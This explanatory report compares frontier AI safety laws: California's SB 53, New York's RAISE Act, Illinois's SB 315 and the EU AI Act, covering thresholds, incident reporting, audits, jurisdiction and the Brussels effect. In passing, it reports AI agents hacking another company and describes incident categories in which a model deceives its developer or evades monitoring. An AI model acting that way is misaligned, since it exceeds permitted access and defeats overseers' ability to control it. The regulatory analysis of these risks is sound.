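# Which AI safety rules bind frontier developers when states, countries and international bodies differ

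## How a law in one place comes to bind an AI developer everywhere

Frontier AI safety law is the set of rules that governments apply to companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. As of early December 2026, the United States has no such federal statute. California's SB 53 is in force, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act take effect on January 1, 2027. The European Union's AI Act, which covers AI more generally, has put duties on the makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and some Asian governments have their own rules. A developer usually trains a model once and sells it in many places, so several of these laws can apply to the same model.

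The US state laws define the companies they cover in nearly identical words. *California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or started to train such a model, so a company can come under the law before it has a finished product. The heavier duties apply to large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The EU sets a compute threshold ten times lower. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries systemic risk, its term for large-scale risk from the most capable models.

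### Three duties

The most visible duty is to publish and report on safety practice. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write a frontier AI framework describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, post it on its website and follow it. With each new or substantially changed model, the developer must also publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments. The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a listed type, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control.

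The state laws also require developers to report critical safety incidents. These include a few grave events, such as a loss of control that injures someone. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, even if no one is injured, provided the deception materially raises catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. The EU requires developers to report "serious incidents", a broader category. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, lists violations of fundamental rights and serious harm to property or the environment as examples.

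The laws differ most on model evaluation. The AI Act requires developers above the EU threshold to evaluate their models and to assess and mitigate systemic risk. California doesn't prescribe a test, but a company must describe how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities and then do what it described. Illinois also requires annual independent audits, which *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, identifies as the main departure from the California and New York laws. These audits examine whether the company complied with the Illinois act and do not require the auditor to test the model.

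### How a law reaches a company somewhere else

A legislature can regulate a company only if the company has some connection to the legislature's territory. The connection is usually a place of business there, a sale into the market, or use of the company's product there.

The EU AI Act reaches foreign developers mainly through what they sell in the Union. Its *Article 2* covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the Union market, wherever the company is based. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model also counts as placed on the market when its developer builds it into its own product, such as a chatbot, and offers that product in the Union, even if the model isn't sold separately. The Commission allows an exception for some purely internal uses, but never for a model with systemic risk. The Act's text in Mishcon de Reya's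 *Article 2 Scope* also covers foreign companies when the output of their AI system is used in the Union, but that clause concerns finished AI systems. The duties on frontier models apply because the model is placed on the Union market.

New York combines all these grounds for jurisdiction in one clause. The RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state". Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, so a paying customer in New York would seem to be enough to bring a model under the act. A research team in Manhattan might be enough too. The act also bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in whole or in part in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The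 Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contains the same bar in its engrossed text, the version one chamber passed.

SB 53 has no territorial clause, so how far it reaches outside California is uncertain. The gap matters less because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in the state. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that the explicit territorial limit in New York's law could help it survive a challenge under the Dormant Commerce Clause, the constitutional doctrine that stops US states from unduly burdening interstate trade.

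### Laws, codes and pledges

SB 53 is law in the ordinary sense. A company that breaks it faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only California's attorney general can seek. Other documents look much like SB 53 but have a different legal force.

Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) describes the EU's Code of Practice as a voluntary tool, prepared by independent experts, that helps developers demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. Under Article 55 of the Act, developers of models with systemic risk may rely on a code to show that they meet their duties until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a formal technical specification that would then serve the same purpose. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that refuses must still meet every duty in the Act and prove compliance by other means.

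Pledges have shaped developers' practice even though no statute backs them. By CSIS's count, 20 leading AI companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, and no regulator can fine a company for ignoring them. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, though most risk management was still voluntary. A legislature can also turn a pledge into law. According to the findings in SB 53, the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily; the statute makes publication compulsory and penalises a company that departs from its own framework.

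### Duplication, divergence and conflict

When two of these laws cover the same subject, the worst result may be that a developer has to report the same act twice. It must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services and, from January, also to an office within New York's Department of Financial Services. The duties in both statutes apply in addition to those under other laws, so filing in one state does not excuse a developer from filing in the other. Reporting twice takes staff time but cannot force a company to break either law.

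Legislatures can reduce duplication by recognising each other's rules. California may designate a federal rule on incident reporting that is at least as strict as its own and accept compliance with that rule instead. New York has a similar clause but still requires a copy of every report. A separate bill pending in the Illinois General Assembly would let a developer with a broadly similar safety protocol satisfy part of the bill by agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under the EU AI Act's article on codes of practice.

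Two rules diverge when one requires more than the other. California gives a developer 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. New York gives 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. A company that files with both states' offices within New York's limit will ordinarily meet both deadlines, so New York's is the binding requirement on timing, meaning the one that determines what the developer must do. Sometimes no single law is strictest in every respect. CSIS finds that the EU requires developers to report a wider range of incidents than the US states do, but often gives them longer to do it. The binding requirement can then combine the scope of one law with the deadline of another.

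Two rules truly conflict when obeying one means breaking the other. Disclosure laws seldom conflict with each other, since a company can usually satisfy both by telling more people more things sooner. The risk comes from a different type of rule, such as an order to keep secret what a safety law requires the company to hand over. The text of SB 53 in AGORA covers part of this problem. The law does not apply where federal law preempts (displaces) it or where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, and it lets developers redact published documents to comply with "any federal or state law". It has no matching clause for foreign secrecy rules.

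### The Brussels effect

When laws differ, a company must decide whether to follow the stricter one in places where it does not apply. In the best-known account of this choice, *The Brussels Effect*, Columbia law professor Anu Bradford (2012) argued that the EU exports its standards to the rest of the world without needing treaties or other governments' cooperation. Companies follow EU rules to keep access to a rich market, and many then find it cheaper to follow the same rules everywhere.

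In an interview, Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, set out five conditions that must all hold for a jurisdiction to have this power:

- It has a consumer market so large that companies cannot afford to stay out.
- It has regulators with the capacity to turn that market power into rules.
- It has the political will to make the rules strict.
- The rules aim at something inelastic, meaning something that cannot move away. Consumers stay where they are, while capital leaves.
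- Production is non-divisible, so that companies prefer one global practice to separate ones.

Bradford argues that the last condition, non-divisibility, explains the most, and distinguishes several causes of it. Non-divisibility is legal when a transaction cannot go ahead country by country, as with a global merger. It is technical when engineers cannot easily separate the product by market, and economic when they could, but the loss of scale would make it not worthwhile. A company may also keep one standard for the sake of its brand, even where splitting is feasible.

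Frontier AI meets some of the conditions better than others. European customers are as immobile as any others, so a law that applies to sales has an inelastic target. Researchers and data centres can move, so a law that applies only where AI is developed is easier to avoid. Divisibility depends on the duty, so Bradford's stronger claim, that the stricter regulator prevails in a regulatory race, cannot hold for AI safety law as a whole and has to be tested for each duty.

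Bradford also distinguishes the de facto effect, in which companies choose to extend a rule to other markets, from the de jure effect, in which other governments write it into their own law. The clearest de jure copying in this field has been between US states. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amended RAISE Act closely tracks SB 53, and whole passages of the two statutes match almost word for word, including the opening finding that the state is "leading the world" in AI. This is closer to the California effect, an older theory about US states converging on stricter rules, on which Bradford built.

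Similar rules alone are poor evidence of a Brussels effect, because they can have a common source. CSIS doubts that the EU exported its model to the states. It points instead to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, whose compute threshold most of the state bills adopted, and to a small circle of companies, academics and civil society groups that advised lawmakers on both sides of the Atlantic.

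### A simple model of the choice

A developer that sells in both a strict market and a lax one chooses how to respond to the strict rule by comparing costs. Let R be what the developer earns in the strict market in a year, before the cost of the rule, and C the cost of complying there. Let O be the extra cost of following the strict rule in the lax market too, and S the cost of maintaining separate versions or procedures. The strict market then yields R − C − O if the developer follows the strict rule in both markets, R − C − S if it keeps separate practices, and zero if it leaves.

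The developer therefore applies the strict rule everywhere if O is less than S, and splits its practice if S is less than O. It leaves if the total cost, C plus the smaller of O and S, exceeds R.

The following numbers are invented. A developer earns $400 million a year in the strict market, which has three rules. All figures are in millions of dollars a year.

| Rule in the strict market | C | O | S | Cheaper choice |
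|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test each model for dangerous capabilities before release | 30 | 2 | 60 | One practice everywhere |
| Report incidents within 72 hours | 1 | 3 | 0.5 | Split |
| Wait 60 days between testing and release | 10 | 80 | 5 | Split |

With the cheaper testing choice, complying with the strict market's rules costs $48.5 million: $32 million for the tests, $1.5 million for the reports and $15 million for the waiting period. The developer stays because the strict market earns it more than that. If that market earned it only $40 million, it would leave. Extending the waiting period to the lax market would cost the developer two months of sales there, so it releases the model there at once and in the strict market later. Customers in both markets get the same tested model.

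The model assumes that the company obeys the law. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so a developer with billions in revenue could in principle find it cheaper to pay the fine than to comply. Reputation is a reason to comply anyway, and in Bradford's account it is also one reason why companies that could follow different standards in different places choose not to.

### Why evaluations travel and filings stay put

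A model is a single file of numerical weights, so what a developer learns by testing it before release holds wherever the model is sold. Once the company has tested the model for one regulator, it pays almost nothing more to offer the tested version elsewhere. To really limit testing to one market, it would have to build and maintain a second model that skipped the tests, which is why S is high in the first row of the table. Fixes that the company trains into the weights also apply everywhere the model is sold. Safeguards outside the model are easier to vary by market, since a company can switch a filter on or off according to the user's location.

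Developers can easily meet publication and filing rules separately in each jurisdiction. Filing a report with one agency creates no duty to send it to another, and a lawyer can draft a framework whose promises cover only models offered in a named jurisdiction. Anyone can read the framework once it is online, but the enforceable commitment may still apply only in that jurisdiction. Similarly, a strict evaluation rule in Europe may lead a developer to run a test that protects users in Texas, while the findings go only to the AI Office, the European Commission department that supervises these companies.

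### Regulatory arbitrage

Splitting, in which a company follows each rule where that rule applies, is lawful and ordinary. Regulatory arbitrage goes further, because the company arranges where or how it develops, trains or sells AI in order to fall under weaker rules. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) calls choosing among jurisdictions "regulatory venue shopping" and lists preventing it among the reasons for making rules consistent across borders.

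How easily a developer can avoid a law depends on what triggers it. If the trigger is where development takes place, the developer can move its staff or its training runs. If the trigger is training compute, it can keep a model just under the threshold. If the trigger is sale, it can avoid the law only by not selling there. New York's clause prevents most companies from avoiding the law by moving, since a developer that moved all its research and computing out of the state would still be covered as long as it had customers there.

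## California's SB 53 and how it makes a company's own safety policy enforceable

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026, as the first US statute on frontier AI safety. Its requirements for a large frontier developer depend on the safety rules the developer writes for itself, because the act sets no test that a model must pass and no maximum level of risk.

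### From SB 1047 to SB 53

The legislature had first passed a stricter bill, State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047. It would have required developers of the most powerful models to keep the ability to shut them down, and companies that rent out large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train such a model. According to the bill-tracking service LegiPlex, developers would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year from January 2026 and show the attorney general the unredacted report on request. Lawfare, a legal affairs site, adds that the bill would have made developers liable for catastrophic harms.

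Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. According to Lawfare, he shared the aim of preventing catastrophe but argued that the bill would impose a blanket restriction on applications of frontier AI. Eight of California's members of Congress had written to him before the veto, calling the concerns behind the bill "hypothetical", the San Francisco news site Mission Local reports.

Newsom then convened researchers and policy experts, who produced *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The report set out principles based on "trust but verify", and Wiener sought to put them into law with his next bill, SB 53. The final act has no shutdown requirement, no duties for computing providers and no compulsory audits. An earlier draft required independent audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed them to address opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy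 and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that September.

The committee lists other late concessions. Lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. They limited some kinds of critical safety incident to events that cause harm. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. According to *California’s SB 53*, an explainer from the Future of Privacy Forum, the Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the Legislature under the final text. Its first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027. Anthropic supported the bill, while two industry groups, the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, opposed it.

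### What each developer owes

Some of the act's duties fall on every frontier developer, and others only on large ones.

| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | No duty | Publish it, follow it, review it yearly |
| Transparency report at release | Basic facts about the model | Also summaries of risk assessments |
| Risk from internal use | No duty to report | Summaries to the state, normally every three months |
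| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days | Same |
| Misleading statements | None about catastrophic risk | Also none about compliance with the framework |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation or gagging contracts | Also an anonymous internal channel |
| Civil penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

A smaller developer that conceals an incident breaks the law, but the act sets no fine for doing so. An employee can, however, sue any frontier developer under the act's whistleblower rules.

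### The published framework

A framework must describe how the company approaches ten matters:

- building national standards, international standards and industry best practice into the framework
- setting the thresholds at which it considers a model capable of causing a catastrophe, and assessing models against them
- applying mitigations on the basis of those assessments
- reviewing the assessments and mitigations before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company
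- using third parties to assess risks and mitigations
- updating the framework, and deciding when a changed model needs a new transparency report
- securing unreleased model weights against theft and tampering
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- making sure, through internal governance, that all this happens
- managing catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight

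According to the committee's analysis, this requires a developer to explain "whether and how" it manages such risks. A company that uses no outside testers could apparently comply by saying so. The sixth item also lets a company decide how much a model must change before the company has to publish a new report.

A developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

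### Reports at release and on internal use

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps they took to follow their framework. Developers can put all this in a system card, the technical document that many companies already publish with a model.

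Internal use does not count as deployment, so a company can use a powerful model in-house for months without publishing anything about it. Giving outside evaluators access does not trigger the report either. But every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" if it tells the office in writing, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public learns about a model's risks only at release. An earlier draft would have made the internal assessments public too, according to the committee's analysis.

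### Incident reports and whistleblowers

An incident report states the date, why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, what happened in brief, and whether it involved internal use of a model. If the event poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also file reports. The reports are confidential, but the Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general may share them with the Legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government. The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. A state official said it did not cover the hack of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in summer 2026.

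The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish these employees for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the act. It also may not use a contract to prevent such disclosures. If an employee shows in court that a disclosure contributed to the employer's action against them, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. Large developers must run an anonymous reporting channel, give the person who made a report monthly updates, and share the reports with officers and directors quarterly.

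Critics say the act protects too few people. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, wrote that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards, and the committee's analysis confirms that lawmakers removed contractors. The act does preserve California's general whistleblower law, which protects any employee who reports a breach of the law. An engineer outside the safety team can rely on that older law when reporting that the company broke its own framework, but has less protection when reporting a serious danger that breaks no rule.

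### A fine for breaking one's own rules

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to have a safety framework but lets the developer decide which rules go in it. Under the penalty clause, in the text of the act in AGORA, failing to comply with that framework is a violation in its own right, as are failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident and making a prohibited false statement.

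Suppose a company promises in its safety framework not to release a model capable of expert-level help with biological weapons until outside testers have confirmed that its safeguards work. It then releases the model before the testers finish. No California statute forbids releasing an untested model, and before 2026 the company would have broken only a voluntary promise. Under SB 53, the attorney general can sue the company for breaking that promise without having to show that the model hurt anyone or that the release was unreasonable.

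The act excuses a misleading statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time, but it doesn't excuse a developer that violates its framework while honestly believing it is following it. The size of the penalty does, however, depend on how severe the violation is.

The act also doesn't stop a developer from weakening its framework, provided it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. On a literal reading, the 30 days start when the developer modifies the framework, so it could release a model under a weaker rule before anyone outside the company has seen that rule.

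### Whether the law rewards vague promises

A second company that released the same model with the same unfinished tests would probably not be in violation if its framework said only that it consults outside experts where appropriate. Only the company that made the careful promise faces a penalty, so a lawyer advising either company would recommend the looser wording.

The ten required subjects limit how far a company can take this. A framework that omitted thresholds or model weight security would not comply, and publishing a noncompliant framework is itself a violation. But the act does not specify how detailed a framework must be. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), includes this among the choices California still has to make as it implements the law.

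Supporters of this approach can reply that outsiders can check a published promise. Researchers, journalists and customers can compare companies' frameworks to see which ones name a threshold. They can also check a framework against the transparency report for each model, which must include a summary of the assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A company that softens its wording must publish its reasons. Ziosi et al. also defend the law as a way to gather evidence. They argue that AI changes so fast that regulating too early may entrench bad policy, while waiting too long may leave people exposed. The state should therefore first require companies to disclose what they do, then use that evidence to write better rules.

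How well SB 53 can hold a company to its safety policy depends partly on whether outsiders can check what the company promised. Anyone can check whether a company published the test results it promised, but hardly anyone outside the company can tell whether it secured its model weights as promised, or whether managers really reviewed a risk assessment before approving a model for internal use. Developers may also redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, although they must describe and justify any redactions and keep the unredacted text for five years.

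*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), criticizes the law's enforcement mainly for lacking systematic verification. Without it, the paper argues, the state will depend on "media reports, whistleblower tips, and suspicions of the California Attorney General". That dependence makes the law's narrow definition of a protected whistleblower a more serious problem, since employees are best placed to know whether a company kept a promise about its internal conduct.

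### The size of the fine

The maximum fine for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold and 0.01% for a company with $10 billion in revenue. To fine the larger company 2% of its annual revenue, the attorney general would have to prove 200 violations, each fined at the maximum, compared with 20 under the earlier draft's $10 million cap.

Much therefore depends on how courts count violations, which the act doesn't specify. A company that ignores a promised safeguard for six months might have committed one violation, one for each model affected, or one for each day. The act doesn't expressly let the attorney general block a release, but it leaves the state's remedies under other laws intact.

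The fine is so small that companies have little reason to make their frameworks vague to avoid it, which weakens the argument that the law pushes them towards vague promises. They may worry more about the publicity of a lawsuit over a broken safety promise, and a vague framework does offer some protection against that.

### Compliance through a federal standard

A developer can follow a federal standard instead of California's incident-reporting rules only if the Office of Emergency Services has designated that standard by regulation. The standard can be a federal law, regulation or guidance document. It must be substantially equivalent to California's reporting rules or stricter, and it must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. The developer must also declare to the office that it intends to use the standard. After that, meeting the federal standard satisfies California's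 reporting duty, and failing to meet it violates SB 53. The office must withdraw the designation if the standard no longer qualifies.

Because a guidance document can qualify, a developer could turn nonbinding federal advice into a duty that California can enforce against it. The federal standard also doesn't need to require any report to California, so the state might not hear directly about incidents at companies that choose this option. The option covers only incident reports, so these companies must still meet California's requirements for a framework, transparency reports and summaries on internal use.

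The office does not appear to have used this power. In May 2026, Cal OES's web page for developers, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, listed no designated federal standard and directed companies to the state's own portal. Because there was no federal frontier safety statute, the office could designate only federal regulations or guidance.

### The first year

The state has published little about how the law is working. The portal page has instructions for filing reports but doesn't list how many the office has received. The act requires annual reports on critical safety incidents starting January 1, 2027, and the attorney general must produce similar reports on whistleblower disclosures from the same date. Both will contain only anonymised, aggregated information. So few companies train models of this size that publishing even a total could hint at who reported what.

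At a hearing on August 10, 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", Mission Local reported. In late September the California attorney general's office served a subpoena on OpenAI. Its announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), described a wider effort to monitor the AI industry's compliance with California laws. The office sued OpenAI in November.

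In September Newsom signed two laws that could make companies' claims easier to check. SB 813 creates a system for certifying independent verification organisations, which assess AI models for safety risks, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors. Neither law requires developers to hire a verification organisation or an auditor. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes SB 813's scheme as voluntary and notes that if someone later sues a company over harm from its AI, an audit under the scheme is relevant to liability but doesn't settle it. *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026) gives the state until May 1, 2027 to publish the certification criteria.

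The same order asked officials to study changes to SB 53, including independent verification of frameworks, a "kill switch" for frontier models and a broader definition of critical safety incidents. Some of these changes would restore provisions of SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. OpenAI had opposed that bill, but in August it called for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

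The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the resulting recommendations on November 18. They go further than verification, proposing that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline safety standards and be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. If the Legislature agreed, a company would have to do more than follow its own safety policy to comply with California law. Moses points out that California bills usually take effect the following January unless two-thirds of lawmakers vote to treat them as urgent. A bill passed in 2027 would ordinarily apply from January 2028.

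## What New York and Illinois add to California's rules

From January 1, 2027, two more states will apply frontier AI laws that largely copy the wording of California's SB 53. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) use the same compute and revenue thresholds, the same definition of catastrophic risk and the same four kinds of critical safety incident. Neither requires a model to pass a safety test. They mostly add procedural requirements: faster incident reports, registration with the state and, in Illinois, a yearly audit.

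### New York's first version

New York's law began as a stricter bill than California's. The legislature passed it on June 12, 2025, while California's legislature was still considering SB 53. That version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), barred large developers from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model committing what would be a serious crime without meaningful human intervention.

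Under SB 53, a company sets its own limit on risk and the state enforces it. New York's ban would have let a court decide whether the risk was acceptable, whatever the company's policy allowed. The bill also counted a company's internal use of a model as deployment, except for purposes such as training and evaluation, so the ban could have applied to a model that never went on sale.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) lists the ban under "Strict Liability", which usually means liability without fault. The ban's text was milder and prohibited only unreasonable risk. If a person misused the model and caused harm, the developer was responsible only if the misuse was reasonably foreseeable and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

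### What the 2026 amendment removed

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, but objected in a memorandum that it would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Cooley reports that she signed on condition that lawmakers pass a second bill to change it, known in New York as a chapter amendment. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that lawmakers introduced the amendment on January 6, 2026, and finished passing it on March 11, and that Hochul signed it on March 27.

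The amendment repealed the whole of the first text and put a new one in its place. These provisions disappeared:

- the ban on deploying a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the duty to put appropriate safeguards in place first
- the duty to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests
- the right of state officials to see a company's safety protocol with only the redactions that federal law requires
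- reports of events that injured no one but showed increased risk, such as unauthorized use of a model or a critical failure of its controls
- coverage of smaller models that a company trains on a frontier model's outputs, if the computing cost more than $5 million
- penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and the attorney general's express power to seek a court order

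The amended act also changed which developers have the heaviest duties, from those that spent more than $100 million on training compute to those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The June bill would have applied in full to a start-up that had spent $200 million on training compute but earned only $50 million a year. Under the amended act, that start-up must still report incidents and publish basic facts about its models, but it does not need a framework.

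A few changes made the law stricter. The casualty threshold fell from 100 people to more than 50. Unlike the June bill, the amended act requires a transparency report with each new model and regular summaries of risk from internal use. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that the act also drops the limits on a developer's responsibility for other people's misuse. That matters less now that the act no longer makes a developer liable for creating the risk.

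### What New York kept or added

New York's amended act requires a company's framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" ten subjects (New York State Senate, 2026). California's SB 53 covers the same subjects but only requires the company to describe how it "approaches" them. New York's wording gives its attorney general an argument against the vague promises that SB 53 may encourage. For example, a framework that mentions consulting experts "where appropriate" describes very little in detail, and publishing a noncompliant framework is a violation. However, the act doesn't define "in detail", so a court or a regulation will have to settle how much detail is enough.

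New York kept the June bill's 72-hour deadline for incident reports but applied it to a much narrower set of incidents. The reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator, instead of to the attorney general and the homeland security division. The office must consider passing the reports to the attorney general. The public cannot obtain the reports under the state's freedom of information law.

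A large frontier developer must keep on file a disclosure statement that names the company, its New York offices and three contacts. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, and everyone who did in the previous five years. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information materially changes, and pay a share of the cost of running the law. Failing to file costs $1,000 a day, on top of any other penalty. The filing is a registration rather than a licence, since the act does not let the office refuse a company on the grounds that its model is dangerous.

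The office's power to write regulations may matter more in the long run. The office can consider requiring more reports or publications, including information after an incident and copies of frameworks sent directly to the state. New York can therefore expand developers' reporting duties without a new statute, while California cannot.

Unlike SB 53, New York's amended RAISE Act contains no whistleblower rules, so employees in the state have to rely on other laws for protection.

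New York has been building its enforcement staff since the autumn. Its AI oversight office hired its first full-time employee in September, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). The office, now named the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT), opened an online registration portal on November 10, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit a week later.

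### Illinois's filing and reporting duties

WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. The law takes effect in two stages. From January 1, 2027, a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement with the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security and pay its share of the agency's costs. The statement's contents and the $1,000 daily fine are the same as New York's, but Illinois requires the filing every year. The law sets no later start date for transparency reports, summaries of risk from internal use or incident reports, so those duties also begin in 2027. The framework and audit duties begin on January 1, 2028.

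The enrolled text of Illinois's SB 315, the version the General Assembly sent to the governor, requires a developer to report a critical safety incident "within 72 hours" of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. The report goes to both the emergency agency and the attorney general. Some published summaries of the bill instead give a deadline of 15 days, as in California.

Illinois is slightly stricter than New York about when the 72 hours begin. New York counts from when a company determines that an incident has occurred "or" from when it has a reasonable belief that one has, and a company might argue that it may choose the later. Illinois counts only from reasonable belief, so a company cannot gain time by prolonging its investigation.

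SB 315 also requires large developers to publish the risk summaries in their transparency reports in a machine-readable format, which makes it easier to compare companies' claims. It protects the same narrow group of safety employees as SB 53, but it also amends the state's general Whistleblower Act to bar employers from retaliating against any employee who in good faith discloses a violation of the new law.

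### The Illinois audit

SB 315 requires each large frontier developer to hire a third party every year to audit its compliance, starting in 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The company chooses and pays its auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must be competent, which includes having experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety, but does not need a licence or state approval.

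The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the act. But the company may require the auditor to read sensitive documents on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying.

The auditor's report must state whether the company has "substantially complied" and describe any material deviations. It must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website and send that copy to the emergency agency and the attorney general. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the company may still redact trade secrets and security details.

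Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes Illinois's audit requirement as a move from disclosure to independent verification. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act's section on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and truthful statements. That section does not set an acceptable level of risk, so the auditor has no legal standard for finding a model unsafe.

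Suppose a company's framework classifies a model as dangerous only if it can guide a complete novice through every step of making a pathogen. The company passes the audit if the auditor finds that it ran the tests it promised and acted on the results, even if most biologists would have set the threshold far lower. The auditor may recommend improvements, but the act calls only for recommendations on how the company ensures compliance.

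The audit is still useful for checking promises that outsiders cannot otherwise check. An auditor can read access logs to see whether the company secured its model weights, and meeting minutes to see whether managers reviewed a risk assessment before approving a model for internal use. California depends largely on whistleblowers for this evidence. In Illinois, an audit report that lists a broken promise would give the attorney general a reason to investigate, because a company that fails to follow its own framework breaks the law there too.

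The first audits under Illinois law may find little, because the duty to have a framework begins on the same day as the audit duty. An auditor who starts early in 2028 will have only a few weeks of conduct to examine under that law. The act also sets no deadline for finishing the first audit.

### The three laws compared

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |
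| Incident report due | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours after reasonable belief |
| Report goes to | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency agency and attorney general |
| Imminent risk to life | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | Same | Same |
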